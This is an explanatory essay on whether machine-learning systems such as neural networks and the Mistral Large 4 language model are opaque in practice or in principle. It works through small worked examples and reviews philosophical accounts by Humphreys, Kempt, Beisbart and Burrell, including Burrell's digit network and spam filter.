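# Opacity in principle and in practice: whether machine-learning systems can be fully understood

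## What a trained model is and what its makers can see

A system is opaque to a person who does not know or understand some of its relevant workings. In computing, opacity is discussed mostly in relation to machine learning, which produces a program by fitting a general formula to examples instead of writing out its rules. The best-known machine-learning systems are neural networks, which include the chatbots that millions of people use. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard 2024) mentions scientific uses ranging from breast cancer diagnosis to monitoring earthquakes under cities. The people who build a neural network can print out every number in it but often cannot say how it produces its answers. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers disagree about whether better tools and more work will remove this ignorance or whether some of it is permanent.

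### Neurons and layers

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each point in an X-ray image, and the output a single score for the presence of a tumour. With text, software first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The output is a score for every token that could come next.

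The calculation runs through a series of layers, each made up of small units called neurons, after the nerve cells they loosely resemble. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number, the weight for that input. It adds up the products, adds another fixed number (the bias), and applies a threshold. Under the most common threshold rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the neuron passes on the sum if it is above zero and zero otherwise. Søgaard compares functions of this type to a simple tax system in which people owe nothing below a certain income and a fixed share of whatever they earn above it.

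Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.6 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.3. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.5

and the neuron passes on 0.5. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the sum is 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, which is below zero, so the neuron passes on 0. The weights and the bias are parameters: they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that the neuron passes on, 0.5 and 0 in these two cases, are its activations, and they change with the input. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Large language models have other kinds of step as well, among them one that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but these too come down to multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions.

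Without the thresholds, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Søgaard gives an example of a task that such a stack could not do. A program has to answer 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. If colour is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and shape is 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box, a weighted sum gives each object the score *a* × colour + *b* × shape + *c*. The scores of the red cylinder and the blue box add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, and so do the scores of the red box and the blue cylinder. Because the totals are equal, no cut-off can have both scores from one pair above it and both scores from the other pair below it.

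Two neurons with thresholds solve the problem. Neuron A computes colour + shape − 1, and neuron B computes 1 − colour − shape. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and an output neuron adds the two activations.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
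| Blue cylinder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Training

Engineers start a real network with random parameters and let a training program adjust them, rather than choosing the values by hand. The program needs an error score, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

The neuron with weights 0.6 and −0.4 gave 0.5 for the inputs 2 and 1. Suppose the right answer was 1. A common error score is the square of the difference, here 0.25. Calculus gives the rate at which the error would change if one parameter rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. The rates are −2 for the weight of 0.6, −1 for the weight of −0.4, and −1 for the bias. All are negative, so a small increase in any of these parameters lowers the error. The training program raises each parameter by a small fraction of the size of its rate, say a twentieth, which makes the weights 0.7 and −0.35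 and the bias −0.25. The same inputs now give 1.4 − 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.8, and the error has dropped from 0.25 to 0.04.

Training repeats this step many times, adjusting all the parameters at once. The program works on a small batch of examples at a time, in a particular order, and often goes through the whole collection more than once. According to Søgaard, the result is often extremely sensitive to the order of the examples. Older statistical models do not have this property. A Naive Bayes classifier, for example, is a simple method for sorting things such as film reviews into positive and negative. Each of its parameters is a frequency, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "good", which anyone with the reviews can check by counting. A network's parameter is the result of many small corrections, and the size of each correction depended on the values of the other parameters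 at the time.

### The code, the parameters and the learned program

People often speak of "the algorithm" of such a system, which can mean several things that need separate names. Programmers wrote the code, which sets the number of layers, the connections between neurons, the threshold and the training procedure. Training produced the parameters. The learned program, which no one wrote, is the definite procedure a computer carries out to get from inputs to outputs when it runs the code with those parameters.

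In the network for coloured shapes, the code multiplies, adds and applies a threshold in two neurons, then combines the results in a third. The nine parameters are 1, 1, −1 for neuron A; −1, −1, 1 for neuron B; and 1, 1, 0 for the output neuron. A person picked these whole numbers, whereas training would typically produce uneven decimals with the same effect. The learned program, put into words, is to answer 1 if the object is a red cylinder or a blue box.

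Two changes to the numbers show that these are different things. Changing the last three to −1, −1 and 1 makes the same code follow the opposite rule, so a person who has studied only the code does not know what the network does. Swapping neurons A and B, so that the list of nine numbers begins −1, −1, 1, changes the list but not the output for any object. Søgaard points out that the number of such orderings grows quickly, with ten items in a layer already allowing more than 3.5 million. Two developers could therefore have the same learned program without knowing it, even though their long lists of parameters have almost no numbers in the same place.

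A programmer who writes ordinary software, such as a tax calculator, has to decide on the method before writing the code, and another programmer can find the line that applies the tax-free allowance. A neural network's code contains no such line for anything the network has learned from its examples.

### What developers have and what they may lack

The developers of a network have its code, its training data and every parameter, and they can save copies at any stage of training. They can run the network on any input and record every activation, which for a large network produces a much bigger version of the table above. They can also change a parameter and run the network again to see what happens. Few scientists who study natural objects have access this good. Biologists, for example, can't record every cell in a human brain during a single thought.

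Even with nothing withheld from them, the developers may not have a statement of the method by which the network reaches its answers. With the coloured shapes, a reader can work out the rule from the table in a minute or so. With very large networks, Søgaard holds, human experts cannot say on inspection why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. The developers can give a complete history of any single run, multiplication by multiplication, and can find out what the network will do with a new input by running it, but neither amounts to a general explanation.

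The parameters and the code are, in a sense, an exact statement of the method, so the puzzle is not about missing data. But someone who knows the rule about red cylinders and blue boxes can say at once what will happen to a blue cylinder, and can judge whether the rule suits the purpose people want it for. Someone who has only the nine numbers must first do the sums. The difference is small with nine numbers, but current networks have a great many more.

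Mistral Large 4, a language model from the Paris-based company Mistral, is a recent example. The company put it into public preview on 6 October 2026 and says it has 1.05 trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company also released the weights at the end of October. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts machine-learning models. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, so an outsider with that equipment can look at its parameters and activations much as Mistral's engineers can.

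Reading the model's 1.05 trillion parameters aloud at one a second, without sleeping, would take a person about 33,000 years. The model uses only some of them at each step. Many belong to groups called experts, and Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, describes how each token passes through only 4 of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. That leaves 49 billion active parameters per token, or 52 billion with the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. Reading 49 billion aloud would still take around 1,550 years, and the next token may well go through different experts. The spam filters and credit-scoring models of earlier decades had, by Søgaard's account, hundreds or thousands of parameters, and a person could read a thousand aloud in less than seventeen minutes.

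These figures show roughly how large the model is, but its size does not explain why people don't understand it. A million people could divide up the list and read it all in about twelve days, each reading about a million numbers. There is no reason to think that they would then know, individually or together, how the model writes a computer program.

Mistral's own work on the model in October illustrates the same gap. Between the preview and the release, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the score depends on how well the model's attempts at a task turn out. Its result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral can subtract the old parameters from the new ones to see exactly what training changed, but the result is a very long list of differences. The engineers would have to investigate further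 to learn what the model now does differently when it writes code.

### What cannot be done yet and what could never be done

A neural network that nobody can explain today might be understood later, as the script called Linear B was. Archaeologists began digging up clay tablets in the script on Crete in 1900, and for half a century scholars could copy every sign but could not read the language. In 1952 Michael Ventris worked out that it was an early form of Greek. If neural networks are like this, they are opaque in practice, meaning that more time, more skill, fuller access or better tools could make them understandable. If they are opaque in principle, no amount of these would be enough.

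People use the phrase "could never" in several senses, though. No one will ever find the largest prime number, because a proof shows that there isn't one. No one will ever send a message faster than light, if current physics is right. No human will ever hold a trillion numbers in mind at once, but that is a limit of human memory, which computers don't share. Other tasks are impossible only under a condition that somebody has imposed. For example, no one could describe every detail of a large network on one page, but without the page limit the task may only take a long time.

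The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Søgaard quotes, calls a process opaque when it is "impossible for a scientist to know" everything relevant about it. What this definition covers depends on the kind of impossibility meant and on what the scientist may use. Søgaard's own wording is less demanding, since it concerns only what experts can say "upon inspection". An expert who cannot explain a network's outputs by looking at its parameters might still be able to explain them after a year of experiments, so a network could be opaque by Søgaard's standard today, but only in practice.

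## Opacity as ignorance of a machine's elements

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defined opacity for computer simulations, programs that trace how something such as the climate changes over time. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that philosophers had nearly always treated science as something humans carry out and check, whereas scientists now depend on calculations that no human can follow. People must therefore judge methods that go beyond their own abilities. His definitions describe one part of this difficulty, and other philosophers have since applied them to machine learning.

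### Two definitions, clause by clause

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know all of those elements. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the less demanding condition weak epistemic opacity. Anything essentially opaque to someone is also weakly opaque to them, but weak opacity is often ordinary, such as a new employee's ignorance of the office software.

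Both definitions apply to processes. San Pedro points out that only the process of working through an equation, a theorem or an algorithm can be opaque in this sense, not the equation, theorem or algorithm itself. Running a model to answer a question is likewise a process, but the file that stores its parameters is not.

The letter X stands for a particular agent. A tax calculator may be opaque to the people who use it but transparent to the programmer who wrote it, so calling a program opaque without naming an X is, strictly speaking, incomplete. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, notes that Humphreys often leaves out X himself, and suggests taking X to be a human being, or a scientist, of average abilities. X need not be human, since Humphreys was also interested in a science that machines might one day carry out entirely by themselves.

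The time t allows for ignorance to end. A programmer who joins a company in March, for example, may know everything relevant about its billing software by June. Time also matters in a different way in Schliesser (2026), *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, which applies the term "Humphreys opacity" to current AI systems and takes it to mean an inability to follow the steps from input to output "in a timely manner". If analysing a process takes a year, it is opaque in this sense to a bank manager who must decide on a loan by Friday, even if she will eventually know all about it.

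The word "all" makes the definitions strict. A person who knows 99 of 100 relevant steps falls into the same category as a person who knows none. This strictness is reasonable for a long calculation, since one wrong step can spoil the result. Humphreys adds in a footnote that readers can easily construct definitions of partial and full opacity.

Without the word "relevant", practically everything would be opaque to everyone, because nobody knows the position of every electron in a pocket calculator. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader may count as part of the justification and another may find too trivial to mention. He says only that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process. Zednik (2019) is more specific in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, and suggests that an element can be a step in turning inputs into outputs or a momentary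 change in the state of the system. It is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the final output.

Let *R* be the set of relevant elements and *K* the set of elements that X knows at t. The process is weakly opaque to X if *R* has a member that is not in *K*. It is essentially opaque to X if this holds for every *K* that X could ever reach.

Philosophers disagree about how much an agent X could ever know. San Pedro assumes that an agent's nature does not change, so it sets a minimum level of opacity that no amount of learning can reduce. Zednik takes the impossibility to be practical, depending on limited time, money and computing power, and he expects better techniques to reduce what agents cannot know. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, similarly calls opacity essential to the extent that the agent has no realistic means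 of overcoming real-world constraints.

Humphreys' remarks fit the practical reading better. He writes that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations. He also grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions to a simulation's equations, the step from model to application would no longer be opaque. The long calculation would presumably be as hard to follow as before, but scientists would no longer need it. On this reading, a process can be essentially opaque to people today even if it is opaque only in practice.

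### Unknown elements in a machine

In his 2024 book *(Un)explainable Technology*, Hendrik Kempt, who works on the ethics of technology, writes that opacity "is best understood to define the degree of unknown elements in a machine". He describes an opaque system as "one that is simply not known in further detail". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) quotes both statements.

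These statements differ from Humphreys' definitions. Kempt speaks of a machine, so static parts count as well as steps. He defines opacity as a matter of degree. He does not restrict the elements to relevant ones, and he does not name a knower or a time. He also writes about what is unknown rather than what is unknowable, so his formula is closer to weak opacity than to essential opacity. His phrase "further detail" seems to imply that people already know something about the machine, such as its purpose, but not the next level of detail. Neither statement specifies how small a part must be to count as an element.

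Wood and Rebera tie opacity to users as well as to systems, following Jenna Burrell, who distinguished opacity that comes from secrecy, from lack of skill and from scale. They add a category of systems that are opaque in principle, which includes systems whose underlying mathematics or natural laws people may not yet know. The word "yet" suggests that some of these are opaque in practice rather than in principle, because people could later learn the mathematics or laws.

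How much people don't know about a machine also differs from how much they ought to know. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022) address the second question in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, where they distinguish absolute from relative standards of explainability, and local from global ones, and defend a local relative standard. Counting the unknown elements could not settle which standard is right, because someone still has to decide how much a hospital should be able to explain before it uses a system on patients.

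### A sealed meter and a very long proof

A taxi meter in a sealed case turns the distance and time of a journey into a fare. The driver doesn't know what is inside, so the process is weakly opaque to the driver, but not to the manufacturer, who has the drawings. It is not essentially opaque to either, because the driver could come to understand it with a screwdriver and an hour's instruction. In Kempt's terms, the meter has a high degree of unknown elements, which falls as the driver takes it apart. The two accounts agree here if we amend Kempt's formula to specify who doesn't know the elements.

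If the only meter of its kind were at the bottom of the sea with its drawings, perhaps nobody could ever find out how it worked. It would still not be essentially opaque, because the obstacle would be the water and not the nature of the people. Similarly, a neural network is not essentially opaque just because a company lets customers use it through a website and keeps the parameters secret. The company may even benefit from the secrecy. *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) describes a common criticism of machine-learning models, that people in power may use a model's opacity to justify a biased result.

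A passenger who only wants to know whether the fare is right could test the meter over a measured mile, and the parts inside might not be relevant. Humphreys mentions a similar old question about whether users of scientific instruments need to know what happens between input and output in order to trust the display. If they don't, a meter could count as transparent to passengers even if none of them had ever seen inside it, which is an odd result. Kempt's formula avoids this result because unknown parts count toward opacity whether or not anyone needs to know about them.

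A very long proof fits Humphreys' definitions better. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by listing arrangements of regions, at least one of which would have to appear in any smallest map that needed a fifth colour. They showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that no such map could contain it. Beisbart reports that there were more than 1,000 arrangements and that Appel and Haken had to use a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that the proof is not surveyable, because mathematicians cannot definitively check it by hand.

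Every step here is relevant, because the proof would have a gap if a single arrangement failed the test. A mathematician can check any step she likes but will not live long enough to check them all. The words "all" and "given the nature of X" in the definition cover this case. It is less clear how opaque the proof is on Kempt's formula. She has looked at very few of the steps, which would make the degree of unknown elements high, but she knows exactly what kind of calculation each step is, and the remaining ones are unlikely to surprise her.

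Another philosopher, Paul Teller, objected that Appel and Haken did survey all the arrangements, with the help of a computer. The proof is essentially opaque to a mathematician working alone, but it may not be to one with a computer she has good reason to trust. Humphreys leaves readers to decide whether an agent's tools are part of its nature. The answer matters a great deal for neural networks, because people would only ever study them with the help of computers.

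### A table with a trillion rows

Suppose a machine multiplies any two whole numbers from one to a million by looking up the answer in a table with a trillion rows, one for each pair. Given 314 and 271, it finds the row for that pair and prints the number there, 85,094. A second machine has the same design, but its table contains random numbers.

A single run of either machine uses one row. Anyone who looks at that row and knows how the machine finds it knows everything relevant to the run, so the run is transparent to them. But if the process is the machine's behaviour over all possible inputs, every row is relevant, and no one could read a trillion rows in a lifetime. The same table can therefore count as transparent or as essentially opaque, depending on whether the process is defined as one run or as all possible runs.

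A person who has read a hundred rows of each table has the same number of unknown rows in both, so if rows are the elements, Kempt's formula gives the two machines the same degree of opacity. However, she knows much more about the first machine. She has noticed that it multiplies, so she can predict what it will print for nearly any pair without looking, while for the random table she has to look up each pair. The rule she has learned is not one of the first machine's parts.

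Her rule could also be slightly wrong. If one row contained a misprint, she could find it only by checking rows or by learning how somebody had filled them in. So she might understand the machine well without knowing all its elements. Someone who had memorised all trillion rows might still never notice that they were products.

### A network with published parameters

Mistral Large 4, whose 1.05 trillion parameters anyone can download, is harder to classify than any of these. It is not sealed, and its basic operations are simple. But each token it produces depends on billions of parameters, and the same parameters contribute to many different answers, whereas the table keeps each answer in a separate row.

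If the elements are the parameters, the network is about as transparent as a machine can be, because nothing about it is hidden. No one could hold all 1.05 trillion parameters in mind, but the same is true of the table of random numbers, so this limit shows little about networks in particular.

Even a tiny network can be opaque, depending on what counts as its elements. The network that picks out red cylinders and blue boxes has only nine parameters. A person can memorise them in a minute and correctly calculate the network's output for every object without noticing that neuron A responds only to red cylinders and neuron B only to blue boxes. The network is transparent to her if its elements are just its parameters. But if they also include the roles that groups of parameters play, it is opaque to her until she works out what the neurons do.

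Zednik gives reasons to include the roles. Many deep networks, he writes, learn to represent abstract properties of their training environment. These representations do not map neatly onto individual parameter values, and they are arguably much more relevant than the connection weights for explaining what a network does. He also notes that developers are often the first to call for further explanations, which would be strange if knowing the parameter values were enough.

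Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem with a glass of water. Weinberg says that a computer powerful enough to follow every molecule in the glass would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and he asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had the concept of temperature, but Humphreys adds that some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which scientists must introduce new descriptions. Researchers who study a trained network may likewise have every number without knowing which concepts to look for.

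Greif explains why reading the numbers is not enough to learn their roles. Computers model all sorts of things with the same small set of operations, so an addition in a weather model looks just like an addition in a language model. Different sets of operations can also do the same job, as when two neurons swap places and the network's answers stay the same. Unlike a single brush stroke, which can stand for part of a face, a single multiplication does not stand for anything until someone has worked out its place in the whole. Greif borrows the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Publishing the parameters helps people understand how a model operates much more than what it represents.

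Including the roles creates a problem for both definitions, though. Mistral can count its parameters, but nobody has an agreed count of the roles in a large network, or an agreed way to tell where one role ends and another begins. Humphreys requires X to know all the relevant elements, but a researcher who had identified ten thousand roles might be unable to tell whether any were left. Kempt's "degree of unknown elements" has the same problem, because no one can work out what share of the elements is unknown without knowing how many there are.

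One could reply that only parameters are elements and that roles are not. The code and the parameters fix every output, and a role is a description of what some of the parameters do together. On this view, the person who has memorised the nine numbers knows all the elements but does not understand them. This is a reasonable use of "element", but it means that defining opacity as ignorance of elements leaves out the ignorance that makes people call neural networks opaque.

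### Checking, knowing and understanding

Before giving his own definition, Beisbart found a related problem in simulations, using the British Met Office's climate model HadCM3 as his example. A scientist can divide a run of the model into large pieces, each of which works out the state of the climate at a certain time. These pieces are clearly relevant, but there are fairly few of them and their results appear in the output, so she can know something about all of them. She can instead divide the run into single additions. There are far too many additions for her to know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the simulation may not be opaque on Humphreys' definition, even though simulations are Humphreys' standard example.

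He also complains that the word "know" is ambiguous, since X might know that an element exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, also note that Humphreys does not define knowledge, and they propose a more explicit test, under which an algorithm is opaque to an agent who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. In their example, a face-recognition network is opaque to a user who doesn't know which images its developers trained it on. It is also opaque to a user who doesn't know what a convolution is (sliding the same small grid of weights over every part of an image), or to one who can see that two photographs show the same person when the network classifies them as different people.

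The test shows that opacity can have several sources, but it does not settle whether the published network is opaque. A user could learn what a convolution is in an afternoon and still have no idea which aspects of a face the network compares. Whether she has a justification for the procedure depends on whether "the procedure" means the textbook operation or what this network does with it, which is again the question about elements. It also seems odd to call a network opaque merely because its output is wrong, since someone might know precisely why it makes that mistake.

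Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a way out of Beisbart's dilemma about large and small pieces, using Tymoczko's idea of a surveyable proof. They treat a simulation as a long argument from starting conditions to a result, and call it opaque if people cannot check by hand that the argument is correct. The size of the pieces then makes no difference, since a person who can't check the whole calculation can't check it in pieces either.

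Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in this way but argues that there is more to their opacity, and neural networks strongly support his view. A person can check the nine-parameter network's sums by hand in a few minutes and still miss the rule it follows. Nobody could check even one run of Mistral Large 4 by hand, but few people seriously suspect that the computer multiplies wrongly. A guarantee that every multiplication was correct would not answer the developers' questions about the model.

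His own proposal starts from the ordinary meaning of "opaque", which is hard to see through. He suggests that a method is more opaque the harder people find it to know and understand why it produces the outcomes it does. Opacity is then a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, as fragility is a disposition to break. A method can therefore be opaque before anyone has tried to understand it, just as a glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf.

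Beisbart's definition handles several of the cases better than the older ones do. If nobody has opened the manual of a simple machine, the machine is weakly opaque to everyone in Humphreys' sense, but it hardly resists understanding. The trillion-row multiplication table is easy to understand, while the nine-parameter network takes a little thought. Beisbart's definition also covers ignorance that is hard to overcome but not permanent. Before its decipherment, Linear B was weakly opaque to scholars but never essentially opaque. Neither of Humphreys' definitions captures how much harder it was to understand than the machine with the unopened manual.

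In Humphreys' defence, he writes of an inability to "know and understand" the details of a computation, so he plainly cared about both, and his footnote lets the relevant elements vary with the kind of process. A supporter could count among these elements whatever a person must grasp to understand the outcome. The amended definition would apply to much the same cases as Beisbart's, but it would rest on an account of understanding that Humphreys does not provide. Beisbart's proposal also has a gap, because calling something difficult leaves open whether the difficulty will ever go away. Addressing that question still requires the word "impossible" from Humphreys' stronger definition.

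Beisbart objects that if an agent's own interests decided what was relevant, no process would be opaque to a person who took no interest in it. Zednik suggests an answer, which is that relevance depends on the job a person has to do. A bank clerk who enters an applicant's details into a loan-assessment system needs to know what the fields for income and date of birth mean. An engineer who has to improve the system needs to know which internal variables lead from those fields to the risk score. An inspector who checks the system for discrimination needs to know how it treats different applicants. If he lacks that knowledge, the system is opaque to him even if he is too lazy to care, because his job requires it.

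### Degrees of opacity

San Pedro argues that the literature has concentrated too much on whether a process is opaque and too little on how opaque it is. A process can become less opaque to someone as she learns, and it can be more opaque to her colleague than to her. She may also find another process more opaque than the first. Essential opacity can vary by degree too, since agents can differ in their nature as well as in what they have learned. He thinks philosophers should pay more attention to the possibility that scientists may be able to replace one process with another that is easier to follow.

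Opacity seems to come in degrees, and Humphreys' footnote about partial opacity allows for this. San Pedro leaves open whether anyone can measure these degrees objectively. If Ana knows everything relevant that Ben knows about a network and one thing more, the network is clearly less opaque to Ana. But if Ana knows only how it handles grammar and Ben knows only how it handles arithmetic, neither knows all the elements the other knows, and no one can say to whom the network is more opaque without deciding how much each piece of knowledge matters.

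The number of unknown elements doesn't show how well someone understands a machine. A mechanic who knows every part of a taxi meter except the one that sets the price per mile can't explain why a journey costs twelve pounds and not twenty. Anyone who claims that a network is "mostly" understood therefore needs to explain what they counted and why those things matter.

### The system or the person's situation

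Greif finds two views of opacity in the literature. Some writers treat it as a property of an AI system and its operations, while others think it depends on the means of access a person has. Greif sides with Humphreys that opacity is relative to agents, and he sees this at two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want to find out. Whole populations of agents, such as human beings, share limits on the volume, kind and complexity of the information they can process.

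The second level explains why people so naturally leave out the X. A high shelf is out of reach for some people and not for others, although its height is a fact about the shelf. If it is five metres up, everyone will call it out of reach and nobody will ask for whom, even though a person with a ladder could get to it. Similarly, the number of parameters in a network and the way they interact are facts about the network, and they put nearly everyone who tries to understand it in the same position. Better tools can change that position while the parameters stay the same.

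Greif nevertheless argues that some opacity may be inherent in computer models as such. He reasons that if understanding a model requires a grasp of how its elements resemble or correspond to the thing it represents, and basic computational operations have no such correspondence, then nobody can come to understand the model by studying those operations, however closely. He also says that people can establish the connection at a higher level, by interpreting the model's output through visualisations and other forms that suit them. His argument therefore rules out reading the meaning of a network directly from its individual multiplications, but leaves open the possibility that researchers could find that meaning in larger patterns of activity, if they can identify them.

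## Opacity from secrecy, from lack of skill and from scale

A woman refused a loan by her bank's software may not understand the decision because the bank keeps its method secret, because she can't read code, or because nobody at the bank understands it either. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) separated these three situations and argued that each needs a different remedy. She wrote about systems that sort people and messages, such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection, but later writers have applied her division to machine learning in general.

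### Three obstacles and their remedies

Companies and governments may keep software secret to protect an advantage over competitors or to hide something unlawful. Some systems also work only if they are secret. For example, a spammer who had a spam filter's list of suspicious words would avoid them. Burrell proposes much the same remedies as for other kinds of secrecy: disclosure laws, software with public source code, and independent auditors who examine a system in confidence.

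COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque mainly because its owner treats the method as a trade secret. When a defendant challenged its use, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it, but required written warnings about its limitations and barred them from letting it determine a sentence. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that anyone with statistical training could assess the method if they had access to it, so a legal duty to disclose it would be enough to remove the opacity.

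Disclosing code doesn't help people who can't read it. Most people never learn to read or write code, an obstacle Burrell calls technical illiteracy. She proposes teaching more people how programs work and having programmers write code that other people can follow.

The remaining obstacle affects experts too. Burrell describes it as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". "High-dimensionality" means the system takes in many variables at once. The training procedure does not reward a result that people can follow. Burrell also links the mismatch to scale, because a system usually needs many variables and a lot of data to be accurate enough to be useful.

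She offers no remedy for this mismatch as direct as publishing or teaching. Engineers can reduce the number of variables, a step called feature extraction, or avoid machine learning where the stakes are high. They can also test a system's decisions for discrimination without working out how it reaches them. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes a similar distinction in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*. A court order can deal with proprietary opacity, and experts can deal with complexity, but some systems may need new forms of explanation. Without them, people must either accept decisions that nobody can explain or keep machines from making them.

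Burrell argues that people often confuse the mismatch with technical illiteracy, because in both cases someone looks at a program and can't make sense of it. With ordinary software, a better programmer usually could. In machine learning, though, the programmers' code may be short and clear, and the difficulty appears only once the code has processed the data.

If the bank published its code, training data and parameters, and the woman then took a degree in computer science, she would no longer face secrecy or a lack of skill. Any remaining difficulty would have another source. Burrell tried this on two small systems that she had full access to and knew how to read.

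### Twenty-five units and ten digits

Burrell's first system is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 8 by 8 pixels, so the input is a list of 64 brightness values. These go to a hidden layer of 25 units (neurons), which sits between the input and the output. The output layer gives a score for each digit from 0 to 9.

A person explaining how to recognise digits would probably describe their strokes. A 7 has a bar across the top and a slanting line, and an 8 has two loops. If one hidden unit detected the bar, another the slanting line and another a loop, the output layer's job would be easy to describe.

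The units are easy to inspect because each one's 64 weights, one per pixel, can be drawn as a small picture, with light squares for large weights and dark squares for small ones. Burrell displayed all 25 pictures and found nothing that matched a stroke. She then retrained the network on the same images and got a different set of 25 pictures. The second run had started from different random parameters and arrived at different weights that do the same job.

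This demonstration shows that an expert with full access may not find the familiar parts she expected, but the network may still have an intelligible method. Two training runs can produce different parameters that carry out the same learned program, as when two neurons swap places. The pictures show which pixels raise or lower a unit's sum, but not which digits activate the unit in practice or what the output layer does with the result. An investigator could record each unit's activations over thousands of images, or switch off one unit at a time and see which digits the network then gets wrong. Burrell's evidence suggests that the units are not stroke detectors and that a quick look at the pictures is not enough to understand them.

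### The filter and the scam letter

The spam filter is simpler, and Burrell could follow how it classifies an email from start to finish. It comes from a programming course, and the instructions for students, *Programming Exercise 6*, describe each step.

First, the software simplifies each email. It changes capitals to small letters, replaces every web address with "httpaddr", every dollar sign with "dollar" and every number with "number", and cuts off word endings, so that "discounted" and "discounting" both become "discount". Then, for each of 1,899 common words, it records 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Word order and repetition make no difference. In the exercise's sample email, a message about the cost of hosting a website, 45 of the 1,899 entries are 1.

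The filter is a linear model, which gives each word one weight and adds up the weights of the words that are present:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₈₉₉*x*₁₈₉₉

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the email contains the first word and 0 if it doesn't, *w*₁ is that word's weight, and *b* is a bias. If the score is above zero, the filter labels the email as spam. The training method, a support vector machine, uses 4,000 examples to look for weights that leave as wide a gap as possible between the two kinds of email. According to the exercise, the trained filter correctly classifies about 98.5% of 1,000 emails that it didn't train on.

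In Burrell's version, "our" has the largest weight, 0.50, followed by "click" at 0.46. The weight for "Nigeria" is about −0.002, so the word counts very slightly towards an email being genuine. This is odd given the "Nigerian" scam letters, in which a stranger asks for help moving a fortune out of a foreign country.

Burrell gave the filter a letter of this kind, and it classified the letter as spam. When she removed the references to money and the word "please", the filter no longer classified it as spam. Removing a word subtracts exactly its weight from the score. The exercise lists "dollar", "dollarnumb" (a dollar sign followed by a number) and "pleas" among the fifteen strongest signs of spam, so these few deletions brought the score below zero.

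A human reader recognises such a letter by its story, in which a stranger urgently needs help moving a large sum and has chosen the reader to provide it. Removing the mention of money might also make the letter look slightly less like a scam to a person, but hardly anyone would say that its politeness gave it away. Burrell argues that people classify spam by genre, while the filter uses a collection of separate words. The filter classified the original letter correctly, but not for a reason a person would give.

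### A verdict that anyone can check

This filter is a poor example of opacity because a patient schoolchild could work through it by hand. For the sample email, she would look up 45 weights, add them to the bias and check whether the total was above zero. She could then say exactly how much each word contributed and which deletions would change the result, a more complete explanation than most human decisions come with.

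Scale changes this less than one might expect. According to the exercise, filters in practice often use lists of 10,000 to 50,000 words. A longer list takes longer to read, but the sum for any one email still includes only the words in that email.

Burrell's two systems have almost the same number of parameters, so size does not explain why one is more opaque than the other. If each neuron in the digit network has one bias, as is usual, the network has 25 × 65 + 10 × 26 = 1,885 parameters, compared with the spam filter's 1,900. But each weight in the filter belongs to a word that people can read, whereas the network's weights belong to units that nobody has named.

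The spam filter lacks a reason that people find satisfying. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call a model inscrutable if people can't get a sensible description of its rules, and nonintuitive if they have the rules but can't see why these should be the rules. Burrell's filter is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. Selbst and Barocas argue that to learn why a model has the rules it does, people need an account of how developers made it as well as of the model itself.

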